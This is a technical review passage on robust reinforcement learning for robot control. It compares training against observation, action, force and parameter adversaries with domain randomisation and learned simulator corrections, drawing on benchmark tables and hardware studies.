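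In most cases, policies trained against one kind of adversary performed worse against the other. Each drop was measured from the policy's score against its own training adversary. The drops therefore show that protection against one attack does not fully carry over to the other, but plain PPO might have dropped further.

Other adversaries attacked observations and actions together. One chose the two changes independently and mainly attacked the observations. A second took its planned false observation into account when choosing how to change the action, which led to a more balanced attack. The table gives the average returns.

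| Training attack | Test attack | PendulumSwingup | FingerSpin | CheetahRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | None | 930 | 917 | 921 |
| Actions | Mainly observations | 197 | 31 | 593 |
| Actions | Balanced | 793 | 17 | 880 |
| Observations | None | 929 | 975 | 909 |
| Observations | Mainly observations | 913 | 486 | 787 |
| Observations | Balanced | 441 | 12 | 720 |
| Balanced | None | 932 | 886 | 908 |
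| Balanced | Balanced | 922 | 798 | 915 |

Without an attack, the three kinds of training look almost equally good, but on FingerSpin the balanced attack almost completely defeats both policies trained against only one kind of attack. Some averages also combine high scores with total failures. On PendulumSwingup, the action-trained policy had a mean score of 197 and a standard deviation of 394, which is exactly what would result if it scored 984 in one episode in five and zero in the rest.

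### Changes to mass, friction and gravity

Erdem and Üre then removed the adversaries and multiplied the masses and damping by factors from 0.25 to 2. All the methods did similarly well at the nominal values, and returns generally fell as the factors moved away from 1. The policies trained against mixed attacks did moderately well under small changes, but their returns fell more at the extremes than those of policies trained against attacks on observations or actions alone. Erdem and Üre did not say whether training against observation attacks alone improved on plain PPO in this test.

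They describe robustness to attacks and robustness to parameter changes as "orthogonal", but independence would not explain why mixed training did worse at the extremes. They also suggest that the mixed adversary's larger total budget made the policies concentrate on attacks and adapt less well to new dynamics. Repeating the test with the same total budget for every adversary would help separate the effect of mixing from that of strength.

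The adversary's limits may also matter. Erdem and Üre's observation adversary multiplies each reading by a factor between $1-\kappa$ and $1+\kappa$. On the cart, a controller that reads $(1+\kappa)x$ commands $-k(1+\kappa)x$, which has the same effect as wheels with $\beta=1+\kappa$. Unlike an error with a fixed limit, this one can reproduce the effect of wrong wheels at every distance from the target. In their main comparisons, however, $\kappa$ was 0.05 on two tasks and 0.10 on CheetahRun. On the cart, those values would cover errors in $\beta$ of up to 5% or 10%, whereas a robot with a quarter of its normal mass accelerates four times as fast under the same force.

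One early study did report that training against an observation adversary helped with changed dynamics. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2017) trained policies with the simulator at its default parameters. They then tested the policies over a wide range of parameters, such as mass and friction, and reported much better performance than the baseline's. The parameters stayed fixed in training, so this was a test of transfer.

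The benefit may have come from something other than resistance to false observations. When Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG policies with Pattanaik and colleagues' method, the policies were often no better than plain ones under observation attacks. On Hopper, the strongest attack left plain DDPG with a return of 606 and the adversarially trained versions with 41 and 24. Zhang and colleagues also found a mistake in the attack used for training. Such an attack is meant to find a false state that causes a bad action in the true state, but this one scored the action as if the false state were real. Training with it could still help by exposing the policy to unfamiliar situations, as force adversaries can, without making the policy resistant to well-chosen false observations.

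Such a result is also less impressive if the test parameters vary only modestly. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) multiplies body masses and frictions by much larger factors than an earlier study did, because ordinary reinforcement learning already coped with the smaller changes. The adversary may contribute little to a policy's good performance over a modest range, so a comparison with a policy trained without an adversary is essential.

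*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, throughout training or only at test time. On HalfCheetah, random noise in the observations or actions lowered the return of plain PPO, particularly when the noise appeared only after training. On Ant, false observations chosen by a large language model lowered performance more than uniform random noise did. Noise in the rewards had a less consistent effect, and training with it sometimes seemed to improve performance in undisturbed tests.

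To test changes in dynamics, Gu and colleagues varied gravity and wind on Ant and the lengths of the torso and foot on Hopper. Gravity ranged from about its normal strength to twice that. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse under these variations than in a constant environment. But Gu and colleagues did not train OMPO against false observations, so these results are not evidence about observation adversaries.

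One experiment compared ATLA with RSC, a method designed to resist misleading correlations, on two robot-arm tasks. In one task, the distance to a door and the height of its handle varied together. In the other, the position and colour of an object did. ATLA's rewards were less stable than RSC's. These variations were present during both training and testing, so the comparison does not show whether training against an observation adversary in one environment helps in another. It also used only three seeds per method.

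Researchers could use the benchmark to test transfer directly. They could train Hopper policies with ATLA and with plain PPO at a fixed torso length and normal gravity, match them for nominal return, and change the body or gravity only at test time. Measuring how sharply each policy responds to its observations would also show whether smoother policies tolerate some errors better and others worse, as the gentle controller does on the cart.

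## Adversaries that change parameters or body shape

A designer who worries that the simulator's mass is wrong can let the adversary choose the mass. If the simulator is otherwise correct and the true mass lies in the permitted range, coverage holds because the adversary can set that mass. The difficulty is finding the worst mass for a policy that keeps changing during training.

### How M2TD3 searches for the worst parameters

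In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) built M2TD3 on TD3, an improved version of DDPG. They assume that the true parameters $\omega$ are unknown but constant within each episode. Mass-produced robot arms fit this assumption because each differs slightly from the next but does not change while it works.

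Like DDPG, TD3 trains a policy together with a *critic*, a network that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. M2TD3 gives the critic the parameters as a third input, so it estimates $Q(s,a,\omega)$. The slope of this estimate with respect to $\omega$ tells the adversary which way to move the parameters. For a cart whose pole has an uncertain mass, training works as follows:

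1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a pole mass and keeps it until the episode ends. The algorithm records the mass along with every step.
2. After every step, the critic learns from 100 recorded steps drawn at random. Its target is $r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the recorded mass, so the critic learns what happens when the mass stays the same.
3. On every second step, the critic scores the current policy under five candidate masses, and the algorithm selects the mass with the lowest score.
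4. The algorithm adjusts the policy slightly to raise that score and adjusts the selected mass slightly to lower it.

The adversary is therefore five numbers, which do not depend on the cart's state. Several candidates are useful because a policy may fail with both very light and very heavy poles, and a single candidate could get stuck at one extreme. M2TD3 redraws a candidate at random if it comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On InvertedPendulum, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten, out of a possible 1,000. Only the difference between one and ten candidates reaches about twice its standard error.

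The parameter value at which a policy performs worst is not always at an end of the range. When Tanabe and colleagues varied HalfCheetah's friction between 0.1 and 4, the worst value moved during training between roughly 0.1, 0.5 and 4, so training only on the two extremes would have missed 0.5.

Step 4 changes the policy and the adversary together. Tanabe and colleagues argue that alternating between them, as Pinto and colleagues did, can fail even on a simple problem. Suppose one player picks $x$ to maximise, and the other picks $y$ to minimise,

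$$y^2-x^2+3xy.$$

The solution is $x=y=0$. If the players take turns making their best replies, $x=1.5y$ and $y=-1.5x$, the values move away from it. Starting from $x=1$, they go to $y=-1.5$, $x=-2.25$ and $y=3.375$, and keep growing in magnitude. If both players take small gradient steps at the same time, with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution shrinks by about 15% per step. Stopping each player's turn early also reduces this divergence, but the critic of an alternating method still has to learn while an opponent it cannot observe keeps changing.

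### A sequence of ordinary problems

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoid training a policy and an adversary against each other. Their method, IWOCS, first solves the ordinary problem for one model. It then searches for the model on which the resulting policy does worst, solves the ordinary problem for that model too, and adds it to a list. After $i$ additions, the method values each action by

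$$Q_i(s,a)=\min_{j\le i}Q^*_{T_j}(s,a),$$

where $Q^*_{T_j}$ is the best achievable return under model $T_j$. The next policy picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. The process stops when the policy's actual worst-case return matches the return that $Q_i$ predicts.

The method searches for a bad model separately from training the policy, so each step can use whatever algorithm suits it. A deep learning version was competitive with the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. The values $Q_i$ never rise as the list grows, so they converge, but not necessarily to the correct robust value.

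A small example shows how IWOCS can fail. A robot can stop now for a reward of 6, or go on and then choose between a gentle and a forceful push. On a slippery floor, the gentle push earns 10 and the forceful one 0. On a rough floor, the rewards are reversed. The ordinary solution for each floor assumes the floor is known, so both solutions value going on at 10, and IWOCS goes on. The robot then has to choose a push without knowing the floor, and either push earns 0 on one of the two floors. Stopping would have guaranteed 6, but IWOCS can't correct its choice because both floors are already on its list.

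The problem would disappear if the uncertainty set were rectangular, because the set would then include an artificial floor that is rough under a gentle push and slippery under a forceful one. Both pushes would earn 0 on that floor, so IWOCS would learn to stop. Zouitine and colleagues justify IWOCS with results for rectangular sets, but a range of masses or frictions does not form a rectangular set.

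### Limits on how fast parameters move

A parameter adversary that can choose again at every step is stronger than any constant error. For example, it could make a block light while the block speeds up and heavy while it brakes. Experiments by Tanabe and colleagues show that guarding against this stronger adversary can lower worst-case return. They compared a DDPG version of their method, which treats the parameters as constant, with M3DDPG, whose critic assumes that the parameters will take their worst value at every future step. With the same parameter ranges, their method had the higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah with uncertain friction, it scored 2,240 and M3DDPG scored −130.

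Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, allow the parameters to move, but only slowly. If $\psi_t$ is the vector of parameters at step $t$, the adversary chooses a change $b_t$ with

$$\psi_t=\psi_{t-1}+b_t,\qquad \|b_t\|\le L.$$

$L$ limits how far the parameters can move in one step. With $L=0$ they are constant, and with a large enough $L$ they can jump anywhere in the range. In training, each parameter was scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $L$ was 0.001, so crossing one parameter's range takes at least 1,000 steps, the length of a full episode.

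The best policy now depends on the current parameters as well as the state, because the parameters limit what the adversary can do next. Zouitine and colleagues prove that their step-by-step calculation converges if the policy observes the parameters. They also trained some policies that observe only the state, and others that also observe the previous state and action, which may partly reveal the parameters.

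The reported scores are averages over five tasks, on a scale where 0 is plain TD3 and 1 is M2TD3. All the policies in this table take only the current state as input.

| Training | Slowly moving parameters, worst case | Constant parameters, worst case | Constant parameters, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with a speed limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

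Averaged over tasks, the speed limit appears to raise average returns without lowering the worst case. On Ant with constant parameters, however, the speed-limited version had a worst-case score of −0.06, no better than plain TD3. Tasks on which M2TD3 barely improved on TD3 also get extra weight in the average, because each score is divided by that improvement.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the speed limit either, because the speed-limited version also replaced M2TD3's five candidates with an adversary network that observes the state, the action and the current parameters. Letting the policy observe the parameters lowered the constant-parameter worst-case score from 1.02 to 0.39, even though the policy could have ignored the extra information. Differences in how well training worked may therefore explain some of these scores.

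### Worst-case and average returns

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation and other methods on 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters. They trained ten policies per method and tested each on ten evenly spaced values per parameter, giving up to 1,000 combinations. The table gives the worst-case return followed by the average return for six of the tasks, with nominal parameter values in brackets.

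| Task and parameter ranges | Plain TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum: pole mass 1–31 (4.9) | 24 / 734 | 318 / 932 | 822 / 966 |
| Hopper: friction 0.1–2 (1) | 2,840 / 2,970 | 3,420 / 3,440 | 2,880 / 2,960 |
| Hopper: friction 0.1–3 (1) | 400 / 2,390 | 528 / 2,570 | 621 / 2,680 |
| HalfCheetah: friction 0.1–4 (0.4) | −340 / 2,790 | 3,190 / 5,930 | 3,140 / 3,890 |
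| Ant: torso mass 0.1–3 (0.33), front left leg mass 0.01–3 (0.04) | 1,590 / 2,280 | 1,640 / 6,320 | 4,130 / 5,440 |
| Walker2D: friction 0.1–4 (0.7), torso mass 0.1–5 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–6 (3.93) | 170 / 2,600 | 1,320 / 4,480 | 1,940 / 4,270 |

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomisation had a higher average return on 13, roughly as expected from their objectives. Domain randomisation sometimes had the higher worst-case return too, particularly over smaller parameter ranges. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the max-min problem is harder to optimise, so when returns vary little over the range, the method that learns better on average also has the better worst case.

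The two Hopper rows show how much the results depend on the friction range. With friction up to 2, plain TD3 already had a worst case of 2,840, and M2TD3 barely improved on that. Extending the range to 3 reduced every method's worst case to a few hundred.

Some of the ranges are also very wide. On Ant, the mass of the front left leg goes up to 75 times its nominal value, and nine of the ten test values are more than eight times nominal. The average for that task therefore mostly describes robots with one extremely heavy leg. On two of the four Hopper tasks, the uncertainty set excludes the nominal robot, because the torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3 and its nominal value is 3.53.

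Part of the improvement may also come from better learning rather than greater tolerance of wrong masses. Plain TD3 scored 3,020 on the nominal Ant, while domain randomisation averaged more than twice that over the whole range of altered Ants.

### What the label RARL means

In their main comparison, Tanabe and colleagues gave the method they label RARL an adversary that chooses the uncertain parameters. Readers could easily mistake this for a comparison between force and parameter adversaries, because RARL is the name of Pinto and colleagues' method. This version of RARL differs from Tanabe and colleagues' own method mainly in alternating between training the policy and training the adversary, and in having a critic that does not see the parameters. The DDPG version of their method had a higher worst-case return than this RARL on all 19 tasks, which is evidence about how to train against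 a parameter adversary.

In an appendix, Tanabe and colleagues report results for what they call the original RARL, because it uses TRPO, the learning algorithm Pinto and colleagues had used. They tested it on the same parameter tasks and do not say that its adversary applied forces.

In a separate experiment on Pinto and colleagues' tasks, Tanabe and colleagues trained policies against force adversaries, then froze each policy and trained new force adversaries to defeat it. On Hopper, the force version of M2TD3 had a worst-case return of 2,640, compared with 820 for a TD3 version of RARL and 500 for plain TD3. They also tested the policies without any disturbance, but not with changed masses or friction, so the experiment does not measure whether training against forces makes policies robust to parameter changes.

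The RARL label is less clear in RRLS, the benchmark from Zouitine and colleagues. RRLS offers sets of forces as well as sets of parameters, and its description of RARL mentions external forces. However, its experiments used the three-parameter sets, and its RARL scores are identical to those in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, where the speed-limited version of RARL restricts how its adversary searches for the worst parameters. The RARL row in RRLS therefore almost certainly describes a parameter adversary too.

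RRLS tests transfer from one other kind of adversary, Tessler and colleagues' noisy action adversary, which mixes its own action with the policy's and leaves the masses and friction at their nominal values. The table gives worst-case and average returns over changed masses and, except on Ant, changed friction.

| Training in RRLS | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | −124 / 2,600 | −546 / 2,351 | 69 / 733 | 114 / 2,965 |
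| Domain randomisation | 20 / 7,501 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 245 / 1,688 | 1,318 / 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 2,032 / 4,001 | 274 / 1,193 | 2,214 / 4,311 |
| RARL, probably with a parameter adversary | 960 / 4,651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 360 / 2,493 |
| Noisy action adversary | −745 / 4,198 | −819 / 1,389 | 6 / 340 | 16 / 1,501 |

Training against the action adversary gave a lower worst-case return than plain TD3 on all four tasks and on a fifth, HumanoidStandup. With ten seeds per method, the differences on HalfCheetah and Hopper are more than four times their standard errors. The average return was lower too, except on Ant, where it rose from 2,600 to 4,198.

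Against their own adversaries, these policies scored 10,990 on HalfCheetah, 3,140 on Hopper and 5,170 on Walker2D, so they had learned to move well under disturbed actions. They still did worse than plain policies on changed robots. This is the clearest case in these benchmarks of robustness to one perturbation failing to carry over to another. The changes to the robots were very large, though, and the earlier gains that Tessler and colleagues reported on changed masses may still hold for smaller changes.

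### Errors missing from the list

A parameter adversary protects only against errors in the parameters the designer lists, and only within the given ranges. For example, the three-parameter Ant task varies the masses of the torso and two legs, but doesn't include weak motors, delayed commands or slippery floors.

Protecting a controller against one error can even make it less tolerant of another that the designer did not list. In the earlier cart example, a designer who allowed for pushes and for a wheel strength $\beta$ between 0.5 and 3.5 chose the controller $k=0.5$ over $k=1$. This halved the steepest slope the cart could tolerate, and a designer who had not thought of slopes would not have noticed.

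An error in mass cannot reproduce the effect of every force, since it does not set a resting block moving as a gust of wind would. This is consistent with Lee and Lee's single-pendulum results, where training on varied masses made the policy perform much worse under a steady push.

### Longer legs and added joints

The only parameters RRLS lets an adversary change are masses and friction coefficients. None of its scores cover changes in body shape, which are harder to imitate because one such change alters several parts of the motion at once.

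Suppose a robot's hip is 0.95 metres above the ground, and a straight leg swings down from in front of it. A leg of length $l$ touches the ground when its angle $\theta$ from the vertical satisfies

$$l\cos\theta=0.95.$$

A 1-metre leg lands at 18 degrees with the foot 0.31 metres ahead of the hip, while a 1.1-metre leg lands at 30 degrees with the foot 0.55 metres ahead. If the leg swings at 120 degrees per second, the longer one lands about a tenth of a second earlier. If both legs are uniform rods of the same thickness, the longer one also has 33% more rotational inertia about the hip, because inertia grows with the cube of the length.

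An extra torque at the hip could imitate the added inertia while the leg is in the air. Contact with the ground is harder to imitate. When the longer leg lands, the foot of the nominal leg is still 9 centimetres above the ground, so the adversary would have to supply all the force that the ground exerts on the longer leg. RRLS's force set for Hopper allows up to 3 newtons in each direction at the foot, while Hopper's torso alone weighs about 35 newtons.

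Even an unlimited force on the nominal robot may not reproduce the effect of a shorter leg. Suppose the nominal robot has a 1-metre leg and the real robot has a 0.9-metre leg. The real robot can stand upright with its hip at 0.9 metres. With its hip at the same height and its leg at the same angle, the nominal robot would have its foot 10 centimetres below the floor. The nominal robot therefore cannot reach this state unless the simulator lets the foot sink into the ground.

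Adding a joint adds variables to the state. A pendulum with one link needs two numbers, an angle and an angular velocity, while a pendulum with two links needs four. The residual is then undefined because the two states have different lengths and cannot be subtracted, and no force on the old model can supply the missing variables. A new motor also adds an action that the old policy does not produce. In RRLS, Hopper has 11 observations and 3 motor commands, and Walker2D has 17 and 6, so a network trained on one cannot run on the other without modification.

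A joint with no motor or sensor, such as a slightly flexible link, is a partial exception. The old policy can still run, and the hidden joint acts as a force on the rest of the body. That force depends on the joint's past motion, so an adversary would need memory to reproduce it.

Trained walking policies appear to be highly sensitive to body shape. In *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) used an evolutionary search to find lengths and thicknesses of body parts that made trained policies walk badly. Walker2D and Ant were more vulnerable to changes in length than in thickness, while Humanoid was vulnerable to both. The harmful bodies tended to break left-right symmetry or shift the centre of gravity. They ran the search on policies after training and did not use it to make them more robust.

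Training on varied bodies can help if the policy can infer which body it has. In *DMAP* (2022), Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis varied the lengths and thicknesses of body parts in four simulated tasks. Policies that received only the body's current state did poorly when the variation was large, while policies that also received a learned description of the body did much better. DMAP is a network that uses attention to control how sensory information reaches each joint's controller. Overall, it matched or exceeded the policies that received the description, without receiving it itself. A body keeps its shape throughout an episode, so its motion contains information about that shape.

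No published study appears to have trained policies against disturbance forces and then tested them on bodies with different proportions. Such training sometimes improves performance on heavier or lighter robots, but this is weak evidence that it would help with different proportions, because changing a robot's mass, unlike changing its leg lengths, does not alter where its feet are for given joint angles.

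## Evidence from real robots

A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once. Its links may be heavier than modelled, its motors weaker, its sensors slower and its feet softer, and nobody knows the size of each error. If a policy trained against random pushes works on the robot, the pushes were useful or at least harmless, but the result does not show which of these errors, if any, they helped the policy tolerate.

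When a policy trained with pushes works on a real robot, the pushes may not have been necessary. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a way to fit a simulator's joint inertia, damping, friction, position offsets and delay to about 20 seconds of motion recorded with the robot's feet off the ground. Policies trained in the fitted simulators without randomised dynamics transferred to three different walking robots. In contrast, *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) reports shaky motion on a real legged robot when the policy was trained without randomised dynamics, and attributes this to small errors in leg length, motor position and centre of mass. How much a perturbation helps therefore depends on how accurate the simulator already was, so a hardware study needs to compare against a policy trained in the same simulator without the perturbation.

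### Random forces on a robot arm

The best practical evidence that simple forces can suffice comes from Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*. They trained policies for a seven-joint Sawyer arm and left the simulator's parameters alone. Instead, they added a random force $f_r$ to the equations of motion:

$$M(q)\dot v+c(q,v)=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ \tau\end{pmatrix}+\sum_k J_k^{\top}(q)\,f_k+f_r.$$

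Here $q$ and $v$ are the positions and velocities, $M$ is the mass matrix, and $c$ collects terms such as gravity. The vector $\tau$ contains the motor torques, with zeros for coordinates that have no motor. The matrices $J_k$ convert external forces $f_k$, such as contact forces, into their effects on each coordinate. The simulator draws a new $f_r$ at every time step from a zero-mean uniform distribution. No adversary chooses $f_r$, so the experiment tests training against disturbances in general, not the zero-sum game.

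In the reaching task, the arm had to bring its tip within 1 centimetre of a point above a table. In the pushing task, it had to push a puck to within 3 centimetres of a goal. In the sliding task, it had to tilt a plate so that an object slid to within 2.3 centimetres of a goal without falling off. Valassakis and colleagues ran each policy seven times per goal, with three goals for reaching and pushing and one for sliding. The table gives the results on the real arm for policies without memory.

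| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Falls in sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Domain randomisation | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, observation noise and delay | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Policies trained with random forces succeeded in 18 of 21 reaching runs and those trained with domain randomisation in 13, a gap that could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, $p\approx0.16$). The gap in pushing, 17 against 7, is much harder to explain by chance ($p\approx0.004$). However, each method apparently had only one trained policy per task, so another training seed might have changed which method did better. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than domain randomisation. Random forces were also far easier to set up, with 7 to 13 ranges that took a few hours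 to tune, while domain randomisation had up to 67 parameters and took several days.

The policy trained with random forces may have done better at pushing partly because its training problem was easier. In simulation, under its own training conditions, the domain-randomised policy succeeded in only 55% of pushing runs, compared with 100% for the policy trained with random forces. Both policies almost always succeeded at reaching in simulation, so a failure to learn does not explain the difference in reaching on the real arm.

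Valassakis and colleagues also added the random forces to a good simulator, whose controller gains, damping and joint friction they had first fitted to the real arm's movements. Fitting alone was not enough, since the success rate without randomisation was 19%, but it meant that the random forces had to compensate only for the remaining errors. The study does not show that random forces could compensate for a badly wrong mass.

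### A torque that lasts the whole episode

Random forces that change at every step mostly cancel out. If a random torque is uniform between −20 and 20 newton-metres, its average over 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 1.2. A payload that demands an extra 10 newton-metres from a knee throughout those steps would be more than eight standard deviations from the mean of zero. The policy will therefore practically never experience such a sustained load, even though the torque range covers the payload at each step.

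Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, addressed this with *extended random force injection*. Their policy picks target joint positions $q^*$, and a simple controller turns them into torques:

$$\tau=K_p(q^*-q)-K_d\dot q+\tau_{\text{extra}}.$$

The extra torque changes at every step in half of the simulated robots, while in the other half the simulator draws it once and keeps it fixed for the whole episode.

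A constant extra torque shifts a joint's resting position by $\tau_{\text{extra}}/K_p$. With $K_p=80$, as on their larger robot, 20 newton-metres shifts the joint by 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. A payload makes a standing leg sag in much the same way. Because the offset persists, a policy that observes its recent joint errors can learn to compensate for it, whereas a policy trained with noise that changes at every step can only learn to react quickly. The offset is still an imperfect substitute for a payload, because a payload loads the legs on the ground much more than a leg in the air, while the offset acts on both.

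Campanaro and colleagues compared the methods by simulating ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, climbing stairs. The robot's body weighed 27 kilograms in training and 22 to 65 kilograms in the tests. Combining step-by-step noise with constant offsets gave a success rate on average 53% better than noise alone. Constant offsets alone did about as well as the combination, so they probably account for most of the gain. Both methods often did nearly as well as a policy trained with a learned motor model and extensive domain randomisation.

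Only the mixed method was run on real robots. ANYmal C walked over uneven ground and carried an arm that was not in the simulator, and the smaller Unitree A1 recovered from slips and kicks. The two robots have very different motors, so the method does not depend on one type of hardware. However, all the evidence that the offset works better than step-by-step noise comes from simulation.

When random forces above 5 newtons or torques above 3 newton-metres were applied to its body, the simulated ANYmal learned to pronk, which means bouncing on all four legs at once. This gait resisted pushes but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot. The researchers therefore perturbed only the joints. These perturbations can directly imitate only matched errors, which are model errors that act through the same channels as the robot's control inputs.

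### Random parameters and policies with memory

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied 95 simulator parameters and trained a policy with memory to push a puck to a target. They did little to match the simulator to the real Fetch arm, and the same commands produced visibly different movements in the two. They also retrained the policy with some sources of variation removed, which comes closer than most hardware work to showing which perturbations matter.

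| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters varied, with memory | 89% | 28 |
| Fixed time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| No observation noise | 25% | 12 |
| Fixed link masses | 64% | 22 |
| Fixed puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| All parameters varied, no memory | 67% | 12 |
| No variation, no memory | 0% | 10 |

Irregular timing and noisy observations mattered most. A force adversary changes neither, so a designer who considered only masses and pushes would have left out both. Varying the link masses helped less, with a difference of about two standard errors. This comparison does not identify the arm's real errors. Observation noise may have helped because the real sensors were noisy, or because it taught the policy to respond more smoothly in general.

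It is less clear whether memory helps. Most of Valassakis and colleagues' policies with memory did worse than those without it. In reaching with domain randomisation, for example, the success rate was 62% without memory and 14% with it. They suggest that their episodes, at 6 to 8 seconds, were too short for the policies to learn about the dynamics. But Peng and colleagues trained on episodes of about 4 seconds, so length in seconds cannot be the whole explanation. Their policy made decisions more often, and their critic received the true parameters during training. Either difference might matter, as might the amount of tuning.

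### Learning the simulator's error from data

A different approach is to measure the error and put it into the simulator. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They first trained policies to imitate human movements, ran them on the robot and recorded what happened. They then replayed the recorded actions in the simulator and trained a second network, $\pi^\Delta$, to adjust each action so that the simulated robot moved like the real one:

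$$f_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\,a+\pi^\Delta(s,a)\big)\approx f_{\text{real}}(s,a).$$

Finally, they froze this correction, continued training the original policy in the corrected simulator, and put the policy back on the robot without the correction.

A weak motor shows why the correction needs both the state and the action. Suppose the policy commands a target position $a$, and the real motor delivers only a fraction $c$ of the torque $K_p(a-q)-K_d\dot q$. The simulated motor matches it if

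$$\pi^\Delta(s,a)=(c-1)\left[(a-q)-\frac{K_d}{K_p}\dot q\right].$$

With $c=0.8$ and a joint at rest, a target 0.5 radians ahead needs a correction of −0.1, a target 0.5 radians behind needs +0.1, and a joint already at its target needs none. Random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 includes all these values, but it has the wrong sign about half the time and disturbs joints that need no correction, so it simulates an unreliable motor rather than a weak one. A learned function can represent how the correction depends on the movement.

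The correction still acts only through the motors, so it cannot in general reproduce an unmatched error, such as a foot that slides on the real floor but grips in the simulator. It also cannot fully represent a delay, because its inputs do not include earlier commands. It describes the robot as it was during recording, so it gives no protection against a payload added later.

On hardware, Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings, because a correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded movements and two robots broke during data collection. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres on a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres on a celebration move that was not among the recorded movements. They compared the new policies only with the same policies before the extra training, so some of the gain could come from the extra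 training rather than the correction. A comparison with policies trained for equally long without the correction would settle this.

In tests between simulators, Gao and colleagues also evaluated a network that adds its correction directly to the next state, so it can in principle represent unmatched errors too. On the hardest movements in the Genesis simulator, policies trained with this network had an average error of 190 millimetres, compared with 129 with the action correction and 175 with no correction. They attribute the network's poor results to overfitting. A correction that can represent more kinds of error may therefore be less useful when data are scarce.

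### A learned adversary on a real robot

*LiRA* used a learned adversary to train a four-legged robot on hardware. The robot learned to adapt its gait to external forces from less than two hours of real data, without a simulator. The method learns a model of the robot and plans with it. The adversary picks bounded disturbances that make the model's predictions worse, instead of directly lowering the reward. Because an unrestrained adversary could cause damage on a real machine, a constraint limits how much worse the predictions may get without information about the disturbance, and the method automatically adjusts the adversary's strength to respect that limit.

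The disturbances were virtual forces that entered the controller's internal model, so the robot responded as if something had pushed it. A virtual force, unlike a real push, can move the body only through the robot's own motors.

In this setting, every recorded step already reflects the robot's real mass, friction and delay, so the adversary does not need to imitate errors in them. The demonstration supports limited adversarial training as a way to prepare for forces, but it provides little evidence on whether such training would protect a policy trained in simulation from an error in the simulated mass.

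### Forces and parameters compared on hardware

The most direct recent comparison is from Cha and colleagues, who trained TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid, in three ways. The first combined varied masses, friction and motor properties with sensor noise and random pushes. The second used extended random force injection, with some variation in motor strength. The third used their own state-dependent torques, plus forces of up to 80 newtons on the body. All three also included random delays.

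On an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, all three methods worked about equally well. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy from the first group fell. Some policies trained with random force injection crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly. All the policies trained with state-dependent torques succeeded.

Their simulation tests ranked the methods differently. When they varied the parameters over the ranges used in varied-parameter training, that method succeeded in 94% of runs, random force injection in 82%, and state-dependent torques in 99.7%. Random forces thus did worse than varied parameters on errors in those parameters, but better on a soft surface that neither method had trained on. Either test alone would have given a misleading ranking of these two methods.

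The mat result still does not show which property of the state-dependent torques helped. Unlike random force injection, they depend on the state and act on the body as well as the joints. The mat also changes several contact properties together, because it is both soft and uneven under load. In simulation, Cha and colleagues could isolate one error by adding an unmodelled spring to each joint. At a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second, walking speed fell to 0.00, 0.06 and 0.36 metres per second for the three methods. An error cannot be isolated this way on a real robot, which already differs from its model in other ways.

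Applying disturbances while also varying the simulator's parameters does not guarantee transfer either. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 by varying friction, body mass and other quantities by 5 to 20% and pushing the simulated robot every 10 to 15 seconds. Policies trained before the simulator included a learned model of the motors had significant trouble on the real robot. Campanaro and colleagues succeeded without such a model, but they perturbed the joint torques directly, whereas the pushes in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* changed the body's velocity. That difference may explain the different results, though no one has tested both methods on the same robot.

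Researchers can isolate the effect of a known hardware change even when they cannot isolate existing model errors. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of crisps under their puck, which altered its friction and contact, and success stayed at about 90%. Cha and colleagues fitted their robot with heavier feet and extra batteries. To compare force and parameter training, researchers could run several policies of each kind on the same robot, then run them again with a known weight bolted on. The resulting drop in performance would measure how well each kind of training tolerates that weight on that robot, including any interaction with unknown model errors.

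## How to choose what the adversary may change

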